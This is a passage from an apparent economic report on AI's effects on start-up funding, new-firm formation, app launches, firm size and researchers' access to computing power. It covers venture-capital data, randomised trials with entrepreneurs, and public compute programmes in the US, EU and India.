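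For a very large fund, the profit on a seed deal matters less than the chance to invest more later. If a $10 million stake grows fiftyfold, the fund gets $500 million, only about 3 per cent of the $15 billion in new funds that Andreessen Horowitz announced this year. Investors also made many small bets after cloud computing arrived in 2006, but some can now pay for every later round.

The median seed round, the size that half of all rounds exceed, fell from $3.5 million in 2025 to $3.0 million in the first half of 2026, while the median Series A rose from $14.0 million to $19.4 million and the median Series C from $50 million to $74 million. A $3 million round is enough to try out a product built on someone else's model, but at $2 per chip-hour it would pay for only about a sixteenth of the hypothetical 10,000-chip training run, even if the company spent nothing on staff.

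These medians describe only the companies that raised money. Among US companies that raised their first round in 2025, 12.1 per cent of those labelled AI had raised a second round by the end of June 2026, compared with 6.9 per cent of the others. Zorz (2026), in *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals*, reports that seed deals in cybersecurity fell for two quarters in a row while the wider US market was strong.

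Small rounds are also spread more widely across the country than large ones. In the second quarter, start-ups outside the San Francisco Bay Area, New York, Los Angeles and Boston made 53 per cent of US deals but received 14 per cent of the money. The Bay Area received 69 per cent. Without Anthropic's $65 billion, the Bay Area's share of the money would have been about 43 per cent, still twice its share of deals.

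### New fund managers

Venture firms raise money from pension funds, university endowments, sovereign wealth funds and rich families. New firms often start with small funds, and some back founders whom established firms overlook. These new firms are having a much harder time raising money than new start-ups are.

First-time managers closed 81 funds in the US in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 479 in all of 2022. They raised about 4.5 per cent of the money in those nine months, while firms on at least their fourth fund raised 88.2 per cent. In the first half of the year, Andreessen Horowitz, Founders Fund and Thrive Capital together raised 48 per cent of the money.

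Stanford and colleagues say institutions are committing their money to managers they already know because earlier investments have returned little cash. Only 18 venture-backed companies went public in the third quarter, while 992 private companies were worth at least $1 billion each on paper. Stanford and colleagues attribute the institutions' choice to caution, not to a lack of credible new managers.

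The effect on founders may take years to appear, because a fund invests over several years. Many of the small funds that finished raising money in 2021 and 2022 have probably spent most of it, so first financings now depend more on a few large firms. If those firms lose interest in seed deals, fewer small funds will be left to replace them. However, *As AI swallows San Francisco, emerging VCs find refuge* (Robbins, 2026) reports some movement away from the Bay Area, with New York overtaking it in fund closings by emerging managers for the first time in 20 years.

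### Do giant rounds starve other start-ups?

The argument that large AI investments reduce funding for other companies assumes that investors have limited money and attention. A fund that puts $1 billion into OpenAI cannot put the same money into 20 software companies at $50 million each. PitchBook (2025) described nearly all fields outside AI as stagnating or shrinking.

The best evidence for crowding out comes from crossover investors, such as mutual funds, hedge funds and sovereign wealth funds, which invest in both public and private companies. In the first half of 2026, they joined rounds worth $325.1 billion, more than twice the total for all of 2025, but took part in fewer deals than at any time since 2019. Stanford and colleagues say this has hurt growth-stage companies, which relied on crossover money to reach a stock-market listing.

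Lenders have also become more selective. They made 280 loans to venture-backed companies in the half-year, compared with 1,119 in all of 2025, though late reports may raise the newer figure. Corporations took part in their smallest share of deals in a decade. Stanford and colleagues think this was partly because they were saving cash to pay for their own use of AI. If so, AI made it harder for other start-ups to raise money from corporations, but giant funding rounds were not the reason.

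Skeptics argue that giant funding rounds do not take money from small start-ups, since the two have different investors. US venture funds raised $147 billion from the start of 2025 to the middle of 2026, while start-ups received $732 billion. Even with money left over from earlier funds, venture firms could hardly have paid for the giant rounds alone. A sovereign fund that wants to invest $5 billion in one company would probably not have made 1,000 seed investments instead. Without OpenAI, it might have bought public shares or bonds.

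Funding outside AI has also held up better than its share suggests. Subtracting AI from PitchBook's totals leaves $99 billion for 2024, $110 billion for 2025 and $89 billion for the first nine months of 2026, a yearly pace of $119 billion. That pace is half the 2021 total of $237 billion, but most of the fall came before the giant AI rounds, when interest rates rose and the technology boom ended. The recent figures are probably too low because the AI label is loose, and a payments company that adds an AI feature can be counted as AI even if its funding hasn't changed.

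Companies funded in the 2021 boom are struggling for reasons that predate the recent megadeals. *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026) reports that shares in companies that last raised money in 2021 sell at a 59.1 per cent discount. Many of these companies raised money at prices they could not later justify. AI may also have hurt their prospects by making their software easier to copy, in which case investors would avoid them even if capital were unlimited.

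Totals cannot separate these explanations, but records of individual investors could. If investors who joined giant AI rounds cut their other deals from 30 a year to 18, while similar investors who stayed out went from 30 to 26, the first group's extra drop of eight deals would be an estimate of crowding out. Ewens and colleagues used the same method for cloud computing. The comparison would be more convincing for deals in drug or medical-device companies, whose prospects depend less on whether AI can copy their products. Researchers would also need to check whether other investors filled the gap.

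Anthropic's listing in November 2026 provides another test of whether its private rounds were crowding out other start-ups. The company can now raise money from public markets, so if they were, its former backers should return to funding smaller companies. The first months will be the most informative, because once early investors can sell their shares they will have more cash, and funding elsewhere could rise even if Anthropic had never crowded anyone out.

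On current evidence, crowding out is most plausible for older, non-AI companies that need tens of millions of dollars to keep growing. There is little sign of it among companies raising their first round, whose numbers rose during the period of the giant rounds.

### Billion-dollar first rounds

A few new AI companies have raised sums that most start-ups never reach, some before they had anything to sell:

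| Company | Founder or founders | First large round | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers | About $113 million, 2023 | Raised $3.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, and two others | $1 billion, 2024 | Raised $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's technology chief, and colleagues | $2 billion, 2025 | Valued at $12 billion in that first round |
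| Project Prometheus | Jeff Bezos and the scientist Vik Bajaj | $6.2 billion, 2025 | Valued at $38 billion by May 2026 |

Such rounds distort the figures for first financings. The money raised in first financings nearly doubled from $15.7 billion in 2024 to $30.8 billion in 2025, while the number of deals rose by 17 per cent. If PitchBook counted the Thinking Machines and Prometheus rounds as first financings, they account for more than half of the increase in money raised.

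More companies have since raised rounds of $1 billion or more. Reflection, founded by two former DeepMind researchers, raised $2 billion in October 2025, one of several billion-dollar rounds listed in Crunchbase's *Startup Funding Heats Up In October* (2025). AlleyWatch's *The August 2026 US Venture Capital Funding Report* (2026) lists a $1.1 billion Series A for River AI.

These rounds are strong evidence that companies other than the existing giants can pay for a new model. At the rate MiniMax and Z.ai spent in 2025, $2 billion would fund a follower for about three to five years. But Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, so the same money would cover less than three weeks of its compute spending. A first round of this size lets a company enter as a follower and gives it time to persuade investors to provide more.

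The founders in the table had built their reputations at large technology companies or leading laboratories, except Bajaj, who had worked at Google and led several science ventures. When there is no product to evaluate, investors have to judge the founders, and past work on a famous model is one of the few signals available. The leading laboratories have helped researchers with that experience raise capital, while also competing with them for it. For an equally able researcher without such a record, the benchmark is the $3 million median seed round, about 1/700 of what Thinking Machines raised.

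## What trials and firm counts show about starting a company with AI

Founders can rent a strong AI model to write code, draft contracts and answer customers, work that used to require employees or a co-founder. AI might therefore lower the capital needed to start a technology company, even as it raises the capital needed to train a leading model. Founders who need less money would be less affected by failing to raise it.

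Randomised trials give the best evidence on whether AI improves a business, because they assign AI help at random. But their participants already run businesses, so the trials cannot show whether AI leads more people to start one. Counts of new firms and products can help answer that question, although AI's effect is hard to separate from everything else that changed after 2022.

### Trials with business owners and start-ups

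Otis and colleagues ran an early trial in Kenya from May to November 2023, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. As they describe in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, they recruited 640 owners of small businesses such as car washes and food sellers, four-fifths of whom had never used a chatbot like ChatGPT. Half, chosen at random, could send questions on WhatsApp to a business adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The other half received an online training guide. The researchers then tracked everyone's sales and profits.

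On average, the AI adviser had no detectable effect. Owners whose businesses were in the better-performing half before the trial did about 15 per cent better with it, while those in the weaker half did nearly 10 per cent worse. The gain for the stronger owners is less certain than the loss for the weaker ones.

Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and got similar answers, but they acted on different advice. Weaker owners tended to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or buying advertising, which raised their costs or reduced their margins without bringing in enough customers. Stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. One cybercafé started renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash began selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

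Newer models may give better advice, and most of these businesses were far from the technology industry. Still, a founder who cannot tell good advice from bad would have the same problem with any adviser that gives both.

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a trial with 515 high-growth start-ups. Every company received API credits, access to frontier models and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. Because every company had access to AI, the trial measures the value of knowing where to use it.

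The companies that saw the case studies found 44 per cent more uses for AI, completed 12 per cent more tasks and were 18 per cent more likely to win paying customers than the other group. Their average revenue was 1.9 times as high, but the gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, so the typical company did not nearly double its revenue. Only about a third of the companies had any revenue at the start, according to a summary by Buteau, so a few successes could have moved the average a lot.

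The companies with the case studies also wanted 39.5 per cent less outside capital, while their demand for labour stayed the same. A founder who would have sought $1 million would seek about $605,000. If investors value her company at $4 million before the round, she gives up 13 per cent of the company instead of 20 per cent.

This is the most direct evidence that AI can reduce a start-up's need for capital, but it comes from a ten-week programme. The companies may only be putting off raising the money, as start-ups did once they could rent cloud servers. *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), which appears to be the registration of the same trial, gives an end date of 30 December 2026, so later results may show whether the savings lasted.

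### Counting new firms

The US Census Bureau (2025) recorded 535,041 applications in November 2025, after seasonal adjustment, for the tax number that a business needs before it can employ anyone. It expected 31,434 of them, about 6 per cent, to lead to a business with employees within a year. Many of the others come from people who never meant to hire anyone or who drop the idea.

The timing of the rise in business applications does not fit an AI explanation well. *Census Bureau Business Formation Statistics* (Finney, 2026) shows that monthly applications passed 400,000 in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and have stayed above that level. They averaged 425,000 in 2022 and 483,000 in the first four months of 2026, a rise of 14 per cent. Registered Agents Inc.'s *Business Formation Report* (2026) counts 576,818 new formations in October 2026, up 8.3 per cent in a year, but the company has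 a commercial interest in business registration, and its data have no comparison group either.

Three groups of economists have tried to isolate AI's effect by comparing places or industries that differ in how much they can use it. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, scored each occupation by how often people used Anthropic's Claude for its tasks in December 2024, then scored each US industry by its mix of occupations. They tested whether firm creation grew faster in the higher-scoring half of industries after image generators and ChatGPT appeared in the second half of 2022.

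Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, used more than 12 million Chinese company registrations from 2021 to 2024. They divided China into cells of about five square kilometres and compared cells where someone had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019 with other cells in the same city. As a check, they repeated the comparison with non-AI patents, and the effect largely disappeared.

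*Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses data on start-ups from Crunchbase and PitchBook to compare combinations of US state and industry by how much of the work AI could do.

| Study | More new firms where AI was more useful | Size of the firms |
|---|---|---|
| Bena and colleagues | Over 20% | New firms had about 25% fewer employees |
| Cai and colleagues | About 51,000 a quarter, or 6% of all new Chinese firms | Only small firms increased, and entry by large ones fell |
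| Gupta and colleagues | 6% | New and existing start-ups were on average 4% smaller |

The increases vary widely partly because the studies count different things. Bena and colleagues' figure covers new single-site firms in a directory of all US businesses. When they used applications for government tax numbers instead, the difference between more and less exposed industries shrank to 3.8 per cent. The American estimates therefore differ by a factor of five, so the direction of the effect is much more reliable than its size.

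All three comparisons also assume that the two groups would have followed the same trend without AI. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies laid off many workers, so software specialists may have started firms because they had lost their jobs. Bena and colleagues found little sign of this, because founders in exposed industries mostly came from employers that were still hiring and do not seem to have taken pay cuts.

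The Chinese result has a different weakness. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so the earliest new firms could not easily have been using it. Publicity about AI may have prompted some founders to register a company before they had a good AI tool, and patents would also predict where those founders live.

Entry grew in American regions with little venture capital, where founders would previously have struggled to raise money. Gupta and colleagues found that venture firms with more of their earlier investments in exposed markets made 7 per cent more investments after ChatGPT's release, with first rounds 12 per cent smaller. Venture firms responded similarly to cloud computing.

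The increase in new firms comes almost entirely from companies that build applications rather than train large models. Bena and colleagues classified "AI-native" start-ups, whose products depend on generative AI, and found that 1.3 per cent built core models, infrastructure or data layers. About 44 per cent relied heavily on other companies' models, and another 51 per cent relied on them partly.

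### More products than users

App stores show the increase in entry most clearly. Tilley (2026) reports that the number of new apps in Apple's App Store fell by 48 per cent between 2016 and 2024, then grew by 30 per cent in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, 235,800 new apps were released, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. TechSpot (2026) puts the total by the end of June at almost 560,000, so about 324,000 were released in the second quarter. At that pace, 2026 will easily beat the record of 890,000 set in 2016. All these figures come from the research firm Sensor Tower. Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) also reports an increase, from 448,000 in 2024 to 557,000 in 2025, using a separate count, so the trend does not depend on one company's method.

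Nobody has worked out how much of the surge in apps is due to AI. Tilley credits coding tools such as Claude Code, which Anthropic first released in February 2025, and the timing fits. ChatGPT had been available for two years by then without a comparable surge, probably because it could not build and test a whole app by itself. But Appfigures also points to TikTok, where small developers had learned to win millions of downloads by working with popular video makers. Cheap advertising makes an app more worth building, with or without AI.

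Downloads grew by just 2 per cent while the number of new apps doubled, according to *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026). If new apps kept the same share of all downloads, the average new app got about half as many as a year before. That is bad for people trying to make a living from an app, but not for someone who built one for a tennis club with 50 members.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, explain why large gains in coding speed lead to much smaller gains in finished software. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and found that the gains from AI shrank at each stage between writing code and releasing a product. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and fix what breaks. The researchers' estimate of the elasticity of substitution between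 AI and human effort is 0.25, which makes the two strong complements, meaning that more of one is a poor replacement for the other.

The standard formula for combining two inputs shows how tight this limit is. If AI effort A and human effort H start out equally important, output is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. Start with A and H both equal to 1, so that Y is 1. Doubling A while H stays the same raises output by 21 per cent. Even unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26 per cent, because the human steps hold everything up. Better agents could take over some of those steps, and the limit would then rise. Demirer, Musolff and Yang also examined four app marketplaces, where they found moderately more new apps and no increase in total use.

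*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) examines 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people launch digital products and visitors vote on them. The annual number of launches rose by 40 per cent in the year after ChatGPT's release, from 29,326 to 41,169. By 2025, launches by solo founders had grown nearly 90 per cent more than launches by teams. The solo share rose most in fields where teams had been the norm, such as financial technology, which suggests that AI replaced some of what a co-founder used to contribute.

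Teams, the comparison group, also use AI, so the 90 per cent figure measures how much more AI helped solo founders than teams, not how many launches AI caused in total.

Teams' share of the ten best-ranked products each day rose from 50 to 53 per cent, even though solo founders' share of all launches rose by two percentage points. Teams of five or more gained the most. Kim, Kang and Song think such teams combine knowledge that AI cannot supply, but they may simply have more friends and colleagues to ask for votes. Because there are only ten places a day, the average product's chance of reaching the top ten fell from 12 to 9 per cent as launches rose from about 80 a day to 113.

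About 97 per cent of solo products launched on Product Hunt after ChatGPT's release had no follow-up launch there within a year, compared with 95.1 per cent before. Kim, Kang and Song interpret this as a rise in short-lived experiments. The increase is small, though, and the figure overstates how many founders gave up, because someone can improve a product for years without announcing it there again. Follow-up launches are a poor substitute for data on revenue or closures.

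### Copying

AI can make an app cheaper to build for rivals as well as for the founder, so the founder may make less profit. Suppose an app earns $20,000 a month until a rival copies it and competition removes the profit. If the app costs $60,000 to build and a rival needs six months to copy it, the founder earns $120,000 and keeps $60,000. With AI, the app might cost only $6,000 to build, but if a rival can copy it in two weeks, the founder earns $10,000 and keeps $4,000, a fifteenth as much.

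It is uncertain how often people use AI to copy existing products. TechSpot reports complaints about poor AI-generated clones of established apps, but complaints are weak evidence of how many clones exist or whether they take customers. Kim, Kang and Song measured how unusual each product's combination of category tags was on the day it launched. After ChatGPT's release, solo founders' products became about 4 per cent more distinctive relative to teams' products, but the gain faded over time. The researchers suggest that people who use similar tools may drift towards similar ideas. Tags describe only roughly what a product does, and neither source shows how long copies take to appear.

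If software becomes faster to copy, a start-up's code will protect it less than its customers, data and reputation will. Those take time and often money to build, so founders would probably put some of what they save on engineers into advertising and sales.

### Smaller staffs

Start-ups built around AI had 25 per cent fewer employees than other start-ups in the same industry and cohort, Kim and Koning found in *AI-Native Firms* (2026). The study covered companies from the start-up programme Y Combinator and US companies that first raised venture money between 2020 and 2024. The AI-native companies had relatively more engineers, fewer managers and fewer entry-level workers. Their valuations were similar, so their valuation per employee was about a third higher.

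Kim and Koning compared companies that had chosen different paths, so the gap between them could reflect differences in the founders rather than the technology. Investors were also eager to back AI companies, and a high valuation doesn't show that a company has high revenue.

Gupta and colleagues reduced the first problem by looking only at 94,789 start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They scored each company's exposure to AI by the jobs its staff were doing just before ChatGPT's release. A company whose tasks were all exposed cut employment by 8 per cent relative to one with no exposed tasks. The cuts fell mostly on junior staff and were largest where the founder could code. Exposed companies became 20 per cent more likely to rank in the top quarter for sales per employee. About half of the workers who left spent around six months finding another job.

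Sales per employee can make a company that uses a lot of AI look more efficient than it is, because the measure leaves out payments to model developers. If ten people at $100,000 each bring in $2 million, the company has $1 million left. If five people bring in the same $2 million with $600,000 of model use, sales per employee double but the company has only $900,000 left. The company saves money only if the model use costs less than the wages it replaces.

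### Which existing firms use AI

New companies compete with established ones, which can rent the same models. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) used a supplement to a Census Bureau survey to measure AI use between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 18 per cent of US firms, employing 32 per cent of workers, used AI in at least one business function. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60 per cent did.

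Among firms that use AI, 57 per cent apply it to three functions or fewer. Firms that used it more broadly tended to perform better, but a survey cannot show whether AI helped them or whether successful firms could afford to try more. The trial with 515 start-ups supports the first explanation, at least for young companies, because the case studies that led participants to find more uses were assigned at random.

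Large firms' head start in AI does not necessarily let them keep gaining market share. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), a draft from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, models an economy in which adopting AI has a fixed cost, so large firms adopt first. As AI gets cheaper, they lower their costs and take customers from smaller rivals, but some smaller firms also adopt AI and win customers back. In the model, concentration rises until about 15 per cent of firms use AI, then falls. American adoption is about 18 per cent, so the model predicts that concentration will decline as more firms adopt.

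Data on listed companies partly fit this pattern. Between 2010 and 2018, the top firm's share of sales rose by about 8 percentage points more in industries where AI job adverts grew one standard deviation more than average. Between 2019 and 2025, the difference was about 0.1 points, indistinguishable from zero. Nearly all start-ups are unlisted, however, so the regressions cannot show whether newcomers took the leaders' customers.

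The two kinds of evidence also measure adoption differently, and Babina (2026) warns in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that different measures of firms' AI use can lead to different conclusions. A company that advertises for machine-learning engineers is probably building its own systems, while one that pays for a chatbot counts as a user in the Census survey and may never post such a job. A modest error in the model would also put the economy on the other side of the turning point, because 15 per cent is close to 18 per cent.

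Lower concentration would not guarantee lower prices. If adoption spreads because AI becomes cheaper or better, the average markup in the model keeps rising, since firms that use AI cut their costs by more than they cut their prices. The price of a given capability has fallen sharply since 2023, which suggests that this case applies. Markups also rose more in industries with more growth in AI hiring, by about 5 per cent in the first period and 4 per cent in the second.

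## What surveys and publication records show about access to computing power

University researchers rarely register companies or raise venture capital, so records of new firms and funding rounds mostly leave them out. But their conference papers name the authors and their employers, and sometimes the chips they used, so a large collection of papers shows who works in a field and some of the equipment they use. Papers record only finished work, and surveys are needed to find projects that researchers dropped because they lacked the chips.

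### Universities and the largest models

In 2012 a neural network trained on GPUs won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, by a surprising margin, and AI researchers soon moved from ordinary processors to GPUs. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, treated that surprise as a natural experiment. They collected 171,394 papers from 2000 to 2019, published at ten AI conferences and 47 conferences in other parts of computer science. From the other conferences they estimated how many papers each type of institution would have published at the AI conferences without the switch. The table shows how far the actual numbers differed from that estimate:

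| Type of institution | Difference in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 in the world | +40 |
| Universities ranked 51–200 | No clear change |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 |

Companies increased their output mainly by working with universities, publishing about 41 extra papers per conference with university co-authors and eight on their own. But they chose elite partners, and universities ranked 301–500 co-authored only about four of the joint papers.

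The comparison is good evidence that elite and lower-ranked institutions diverged after 2012, but weaker evidence that chips were the reason. The same contest made AI researchers more valuable to companies, and Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors whom large firms hired from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. When a professor moves to Google, her later papers count as Google's, even if her old department has plenty of chips. Private data may also have helped the companies. The evidence on compute itself comes from a text analysis of papers, which found that large firms published more on deep learning than universities did.

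In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) classed as large the quarter of 650 notable models that used the most compute for their time. University laboratories made about 65 per cent of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. In 2022, teams of only company researchers made about 81 per cent of the large models. Of the 23 models released that year with more than a billion parameters, companies alone made 16 and universities alone made one.

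The compute used to train large models grows every year, so universities could fall behind without reducing their own. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that training compute doubles every six months. A laboratory that doubled its compute every year would have eight times as much after three years, while large models would use 64 times as much. The definition of "notable" also affects the result. The researchers excluded models that qualified only because many people used them, since companies have customers and universities don't, but they kept models that set performance records, which compute helps to do. They also point out that universities employ few engineers who can run large clusters and that academics often prefer questions that need less compute. The link between compute and the universities' decline is therefore a correlation.

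According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026), industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, and Epoch AI found none from a university.

Universities still study large models. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 6,500 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models. The senior author was at a university for 4,851 of the papers and at a company for 1,425. Only 13 per cent of the papers dealt with pre-training, the expensive first stage of building a model. Most were about using or adapting an existing model, most often Meta's open-weight Llama.

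Academics write three-quarters of the research on these models but build almost none of the notable ones, so they depend on companies to publish weights, much as application builders do. If companies became less willing to do this, universities could still study the old models but would know less about the ones people were using.

### Whether more chips bring more influence

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether papers with more computing power attract more citations, using 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language research. It measured computing power as the number of GPUs in a paper's largest set-up multiplied by the chips' theoretical speed. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 that gave enough detail, the fifth with the most computing power had 84 to 90 per cent of the total but only 27 to 32 per cent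 of the citations.

Papers that used more hardware were cited a little more. Of those in the top fifth by hardware, 14.5 per cent were among the most-cited tenth, compared with 9.1 per cent of other papers. After allowing for topic, year and conference, papers with ten times as much hardware ranked about 3.5 percentile points higher for citations.

This is good evidence that a team with a few chips can write an influential paper, but it covers only papers the conferences accepted. If a group with four GPUs has ten ideas but enough computing power to test only six, its six papers may do as well as a richer group's, but the data won't include the four ideas it couldn't test.

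The hardware figures are also incomplete. Only 38.5 per cent of the papers named both the type and number of GPUs, and authors tend to report too few. When Hao and colleagues surveyed authors and compared their answers with 140 of their papers, 46 per cent said they had used more GPUs than the paper stated and 15 per cent said fewer. Some had left failed experiments out of their papers.

### What researchers and founders say

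Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, asked academics what computing power they could use. In April 2024 they recruited 50 researchers at 35 institutions by word of mouth, on Twitter and through academic chat groups. About 60 per cent were doctoral students. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower.

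Price is part of the reason for avoiding the cloud. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a machine with eight of Nvidia's A100 chips cost less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. A university that keeps its machines busy is like the steady user in the earlier comparison of renting and owning.

The researchers also tested this hardware by training Pythia-1B, a small language model with a billion parameters. By combining known methods for saving memory and time, they cut the training to 18 days on four A100s. The model's original developers had used 64 GPUs for three days, more than twice as many GPU-days. A model seven times as large would still take eight A100s 77 days, longer than respondents could usually keep that many chips.

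The survey's percentages are weak evidence because they come from fifty volunteers, and people frustrated with their cluster had more reason to answer. Respondents may also have overstated shortages, since the results could be used to argue for funding. The number of GPUs is harder to exaggerate than dissatisfaction, and Hao and colleagues found the same median of four in published papers, which are a better source.

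Companies report barriers other than access to computing power. In the Competition Commission of India's 2025 market study of AI, about two-thirds of the start-ups surveyed named the availability of data as a barrier to entry. About three-fifths named the cost of cloud services, and a similar share named the shortage of talent. Respondents could name several barriers, so the figures don't show which one stops a company.

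Some Indian founders and investors complained more about delays than about cost in interviews for Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026). The investor Rahul Agarwalla said that free cloud credits cover a start-up's computing costs in its first year. But suppliers prefer three-year commitments, and start-ups cannot forecast their needs that far ahead. Sheetal Lalwani of the payments company Juspay said he was waiting three to six months for GPUs he could afford. Another investor said that a delay of three or four months can set an engineering team back a whole quarter.

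Two weeks earlier, a senior Indian official had said there was "not enough uptake" of GPUs in the country, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Both accounts could be accurate, because the founders were mostly talking about buying their own chips and the official meant renting time in a government pool. One of the founders makes robots and may need a chip inside the machine, which renting time in a distant data centre would not provide.

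Both sides also had something to gain. A founder can more easily tell investors that chips are late than that customers are scarce. The official was defending a plan, requested by companies in the pool, to let them sell their capacity abroad. A few interviews cannot show how common either problem is, but a government can measure unused capacity, so the official's claim is easier to check.

### Where the chips are

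A census of public cloud services by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) found AI chips for rent in only about thirty countries. American and Chinese companies ran roughly nine-tenths of the sites. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes how this research divides the world into three groups. The "Compute North" has chips good enough to develop models, the "Compute South" has chips suited mainly to running them, and the "Compute Desert" has no meaningful capacity. The census leaves out national supercomputers and data centres that companies build for their own use, and records where chips are available rather than how many there are.

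A start-up in the Compute Desert can still rent computing power abroad. A company in Nairobi can train a model in Frankfurt, since a delay of a fifth of a second hardly matters for a job that takes a week. Location matters more when the law forbids sending patient records abroad, when local customers pay in a currency that is falling against the dollar, or when a foreign government restricts access.

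Building a local data centre solves only some of these problems, because its chips still come from the few foreign suppliers that the OECD's infrastructure paper describes.

Access is also uneven within rich countries. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) found computing clusters at 55 of 64 universities but at only eight of 38 universities of applied sciences, which focus on professional training. In the United States, Allen and Taufer compared computing budgets at 146 leading research universities. The median budget was $6.1 million in states that have traditionally won little federal research money and $14.9 million elsewhere. One academic in the 2024 survey taught at an American liberal arts college whose entire computing facility was a desktop with four gaming GPUs. A Swiss respondent expected his country's universities to share 10,000 Nvidia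 H100 GPUs.

### The American research resource

Several governments now provide compute to people who cannot buy enough of it. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, or NAIRR, which began as a pilot in 2024. Researchers apply for free time on public supercomputers and on equipment and cloud services that companies donate. The pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

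Nvidia's contribution to the NAIRR program gives a project at least four DGX machines for at least a month, according to TechNews' *美國國家科學基金會 NAIRR 計畫重塑科學研究成果豐碩，輝達贊助 AI 基礎設施居功厥偉* (2026). Each machine has eight GPUs, so the minimum grant provides 32 GPUs and about 23,000 chip-hours, worth $46,000 at $2 an hour. This grant would give a typical academic eight times as many GPUs as usual. The hypothetical training run in the section on costs would need a thousand such grants.

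Free computing time tends to go to researchers who already know how to apply for it. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on the NSF's older shared machines. Applying also takes staff, and Allen and Taufer argue that universities with proposal offices win grants that help them win more. Grants have also become harder to win. In the 2025 financial year, the NSF made about 20 per cent fewer new grants, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26 to 19 per cent.

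The NSF is now trying to make the NAIRR pilot permanent and spread it more widely. In August 2026 it announced a $100 million programme that will start with ten regional hubs (Bennet 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). In September it awarded $35 million for a NAIRR operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center.

### Europe's supercomputers and gigafactories

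One of the European Union's two schemes, AI factories, sets up support centres around public supercomputers, where start-ups and small firms can get free computing time to develop products. The largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. If it were used for nothing else, JUPITER could finish the hypothetical training run in about six weeks.

In *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), EuroHPC JU places JUPITER among the ten most powerful systems in the world and expects a second machine of its class in 2027. But the ranking covers only systems whose owners submit them, and the companies with the largest AI clusters mostly don't submit theirs.

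The gigafactories are meant to be much larger. In July 2026 the EU opened bidding for up to seven, each needing at least €4–5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). At $40,000 a chip, €4.5 billion would buy more than 100,000 chips if none of it went to buildings. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* describes a plan to raise over €10 billion of public money and attract another €20 billion from private investors. Only about €1 billion is committed so far, according to Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026), and the chips will still be American.

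It is unclear how much of this will reach independent developers. The tender calls for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model", so the operators will need paying customers. A young laboratory with weak credit could end up behind the same large companies that reserve capacity from commercial clouds. It would do better if governments bought part of the capacity in advance and passed it on cheaply, as India has started to do.

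### India's subsidised chips

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of Rs 104 billion (roughly $1.1 billion) over five years. Private companies supply the chips, and the state pays part of the cost. *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) reports a pool of more than 38,000 GPUs, each available for about Rs 65 (70 cents) an hour. The suppliers' lowest bids averaged nearly Rs 115 after three rounds, so users pay a little over half the cost.

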